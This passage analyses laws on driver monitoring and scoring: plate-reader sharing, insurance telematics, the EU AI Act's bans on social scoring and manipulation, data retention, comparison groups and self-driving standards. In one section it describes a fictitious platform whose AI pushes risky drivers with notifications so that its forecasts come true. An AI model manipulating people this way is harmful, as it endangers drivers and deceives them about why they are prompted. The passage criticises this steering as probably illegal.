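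How well rules on sharing street data work depends heavily on whether anyone checks that they are followed. California forbids its police to share plate-reader records with agencies outside the state, and in 2025 it sued the city of El Cajon for doing so. If every search were logged and someone outside the police regularly read the log, it would be much easier to find such breaches, as well as searches by outside agencies like those in Mountain View.

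### Attaching a sanction

California directly limits how insurers can use premiums to reward or punish drivers. Under a ballot measure that voters passed in 1988, insurers must base car premiums mainly on a customer's safety record, annual mileage and years of driving experience. CalMatters' *Proposal would allow drivers to trade personal data for potentially lower insurance* (2026) describes AB 311, a bill that would let drivers opt in to monitoring by their insurers in return for possible discounts. The state's Insurance Department opposed the bill in July 2026, as did consumer and privacy groups.

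The AI Act's ban on social scoring is the broadest European limit on sanctions. Under Article 5(1)(c), a practice is illegal only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Somebody supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, using their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics.
3. The resulting score leads to worse treatment, or could do so, and that treatment either takes place in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

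The European Commission reads most of these terms broadly in its Guidelines. Social behaviour includes whether a person obeys traffic rules. A score can be a number, a ranking or a label, and one organisation can produce it for another to use. The terms can still cover a decision made by a human if the score plays a sufficiently important part in it. They may also cover a reward, because giving some people priority for housing puts others further back in the queue. The Guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

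The first condition leaves a large gap, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A tariff that deducts 20 points for each instance of speeding may therefore not be an AI system. The same goes for a fixed table that a city uses to deduct points from its residents. Other laws, such as the GDPR, would still apply to both.

Suppose an insurer's AI system finds that a woman called Maria speeds on a quarter of her trips. Her record could have three consequences.

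| Consequence | Related to driving? | Proportionate? | Under the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her motor premium rises by 15%, in line with her extra risk | yes | yes | legal |
| A bank's AI system uses the record to refuse her a loan | no | doubtful | very probably illegal |
| The city's AI system uses it to end her tenancy in public housing | no | no | illegal |

One of the European Commission's examples of legitimate scoring is almost identical to the first case. An insurer that offers telematics tariffs may charge a driver more for speeding or other unsafe driving, provided that the increase is proportionate to the risky behaviour. Doubling Maria's premium when her expected claims had risen by 15% would probably fail that test. The example leaves unclear whether an insurer may charge more to a night nurse who drives safely but whose hours add to her risk. The insurer could do so if the increase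 must be proportionate to expected claims, but not if it must be proportionate to how badly she has behaved.

In the loan case, the bank might argue that people who speed also miss more repayments. The most important open question about the ban is whether such a correlation makes driving and borrowing "related" contexts. The Guidelines suggest that it doesn't. One of their examples of illegal scoring is a welfare agency that predicts fraud from data such as beneficiaries' performance at work and whether they have an internet connection. An agency would have little reason to use such data unless they seemed to improve its predictions. If correlation were enough, the first part of the third condition would stop only inaccurate scores. EU consumer credit law also requires lenders to assess borrowers on their income, expenses and other financial circumstances, so a lender could count an unpaid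 speeding fine as a debt but not the speeding itself.

The housing case fails on both grounds. The Guidelines condemn a municipality that withdraws benefits from residents because they volunteer too little or return library books late. They also condemn an agency that takes children from their families over matters as minor as traffic fines. Losing a home over speeding is close to both examples. China's court blacklists, which bar debtors from flying, would be harder to judge, because they may not involve AI and they penalise people for disobeying a court.

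A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban has applied since February 2025, but FPF found that no authority had announced any action under it. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, completed its first inspections for banned AI practices in September 2026, according to its *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026).

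An amendment to the Act, in force since 27 July 2026, did not change the social-scoring ban. It added bans on AI that makes child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the wording. More importantly for drivers and borrowers, the amendment postponed most duties on "high-risk" AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027. According to the National Law Review, these systems include those used for credit assessment and law enforcement. A bank that lawfully scores Maria on her income therefore has another year before it must meet the Act's standards for high-risk systems, which include human oversight. The only kinds of insurance on the high-risk list are life and health, so motor insurance isn't covered.

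### Does any rule reach steering?

None of these laws forbids an operator from making people behave more regularly so that its predictions come true. The European Commission lists "steer good behaviour" among the benefits of scoring, though by this the Commission means better conduct rather than more accurate predictions.

The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation comes closest to prohibiting platforms from steering people to match forecasts. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, the ban applies only if an AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, aims to distort people's behaviour materially or has that effect, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Shmueli and Tafti's fictitious platform sends its riskiest drivers more notifications so that they use its app at the wheel as much as it forecast. This is probably illegal, because the drivers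 don't know why the notifications come, their behaviour changes, and a crash is plainly a significant harm. If the platform instead made people at home open a shopping app as often as it had forecast, the steering would be just as effective, but usually nobody would suffer significant harm, so the ban would not apply.

The harm condition also makes it hard to use the ban against a ride-hailing app that uses an arbitrary earnings target to keep a driver working, since an extra half-hour of driving may not seriously harm him. If the app analysed his voice to detect when he felt low, it would probably break a separate ban on inferring emotions at work, which requires no proof of harm. That ban has an exception for medical and safety uses. The Bundesnetzagentur also says fatigue doesn't count as an emotion, so an alarm that wakes a trucker whose eyes are closing remains legal.

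The GDPR can apply to steering indirectly, through its rule on purposes. An operator that uses personal data to bring people closer to its forecasts should have to tell them so, and a driver who read such a notice might well refuse. The EU's Digital Services Act goes a little further, requiring the largest online platforms to assess the risks their recommender systems create and to offer users at least one version that doesn't rely on profiling. Insurers, carmakers and cities don't have these duties.

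### Proposals for reform

One proposal is to keep data from safety systems out of insurance pricing. The EU's limits on what speed assistance may record already have this effect. Many more drivers would switch the system off if its warnings could raise their premiums. Insurers object that basing prices on driving data makes driving safer, and Jin and Vasserman's study is good evidence for this. A law could keep that benefit by allowing a separate pricing device, which the customer chooses to use and the insurer removes after a few months, without giving insurers access to the car's own safety records.

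Short retention limits would reduce what anyone can do with the records later. New Hampshire requires police to delete plate-reader records within three minutes unless the plate matches one on a list. Flock normally keeps them for 30 days. In a city whose cameras log a million plates a day, police would hold about 30 million records at any time under Flock's rule and about 2,000 under New Hampshire's. Police object that victims often report a crime days after the car has gone. That justifies keeping some records longer than three minutes, but not necessarily for 30 days. A police force could check how old the records were when they helped lead to an arrest, and set its limit accordingly.

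Deletion can also harm the people in the records. A driver who disputes her score may need the record of the trip on which she braked for a child. An insurer could keep the trip details until the appeal deadline passes, then delete them and keep only the score.

A third proposal would make operators leave a random group of people alone for comparison. If the group is wholly unmonitored, the comparison can show whether monitoring reduces claims or crashes, because insurers and police record these anyway. But testing whether influencing drivers makes forecasts more accurate requires data on how the comparison group brakes, so the operator needs a group that agrees to recording but gets no prompts or sanctions. In the earlier warning-tone example, an auditor who saw the forecast errors for both groups would know that most of the apparent accuracy came from changing how people drove.

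It would be wrong to leave a dangerous school crossing without a camera for years just to improve a study, and police and road-safety officials may object to a comparison group because it goes without protection. But few cities can afford to install all their cameras at once, so they could draw lots for the order and compare the early sites with the late ones. Drawing lots would also have prevented much of the argument over regression to the mean in studies of speed cameras.

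Regulators could also measure an operator's performative power, which is how far it can change people's behaviour. A high figure should lead to closer inspection rather than a fine because, as companies would point out, being able to influence people isn't the same as harming them. Companies would also object that the tests reveal trade secrets and are expensive, though the expense is a weaker objection because large platforms already run such experiments for their own purposes. Under the Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request data from the largest platforms to study certain risks. Extending that right to insurers' and carmakers' scoring systems would let outsiders check those systems too, provided they also got the forecasts.

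Finally, a government can require self-driving cars to adapt to people. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A carmaker that has to meet such a standard on ordinary streets can't excuse a crash by saying that pedestrians should have been more predictable. The standard requires only the competence of a careful human, and Waymo's record on city streets suggests that cars can meet it without new rules for pedestrians. This answers an objection the industry can raise, that waiting for cars to handle every oddity would lead to more deaths if they already crash less than people do.

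Cities can also change the road itself, with raised crossings, narrower lanes or roundabouts. Like speed bumps, these slow drivers without recording anyone, so they need no appeals process. They cost more than a camera at many sites, take longer to build and bring in no fines. Raised crossings also slow ambulances, so a city may still prefer cameras on the main routes to its hospitals.
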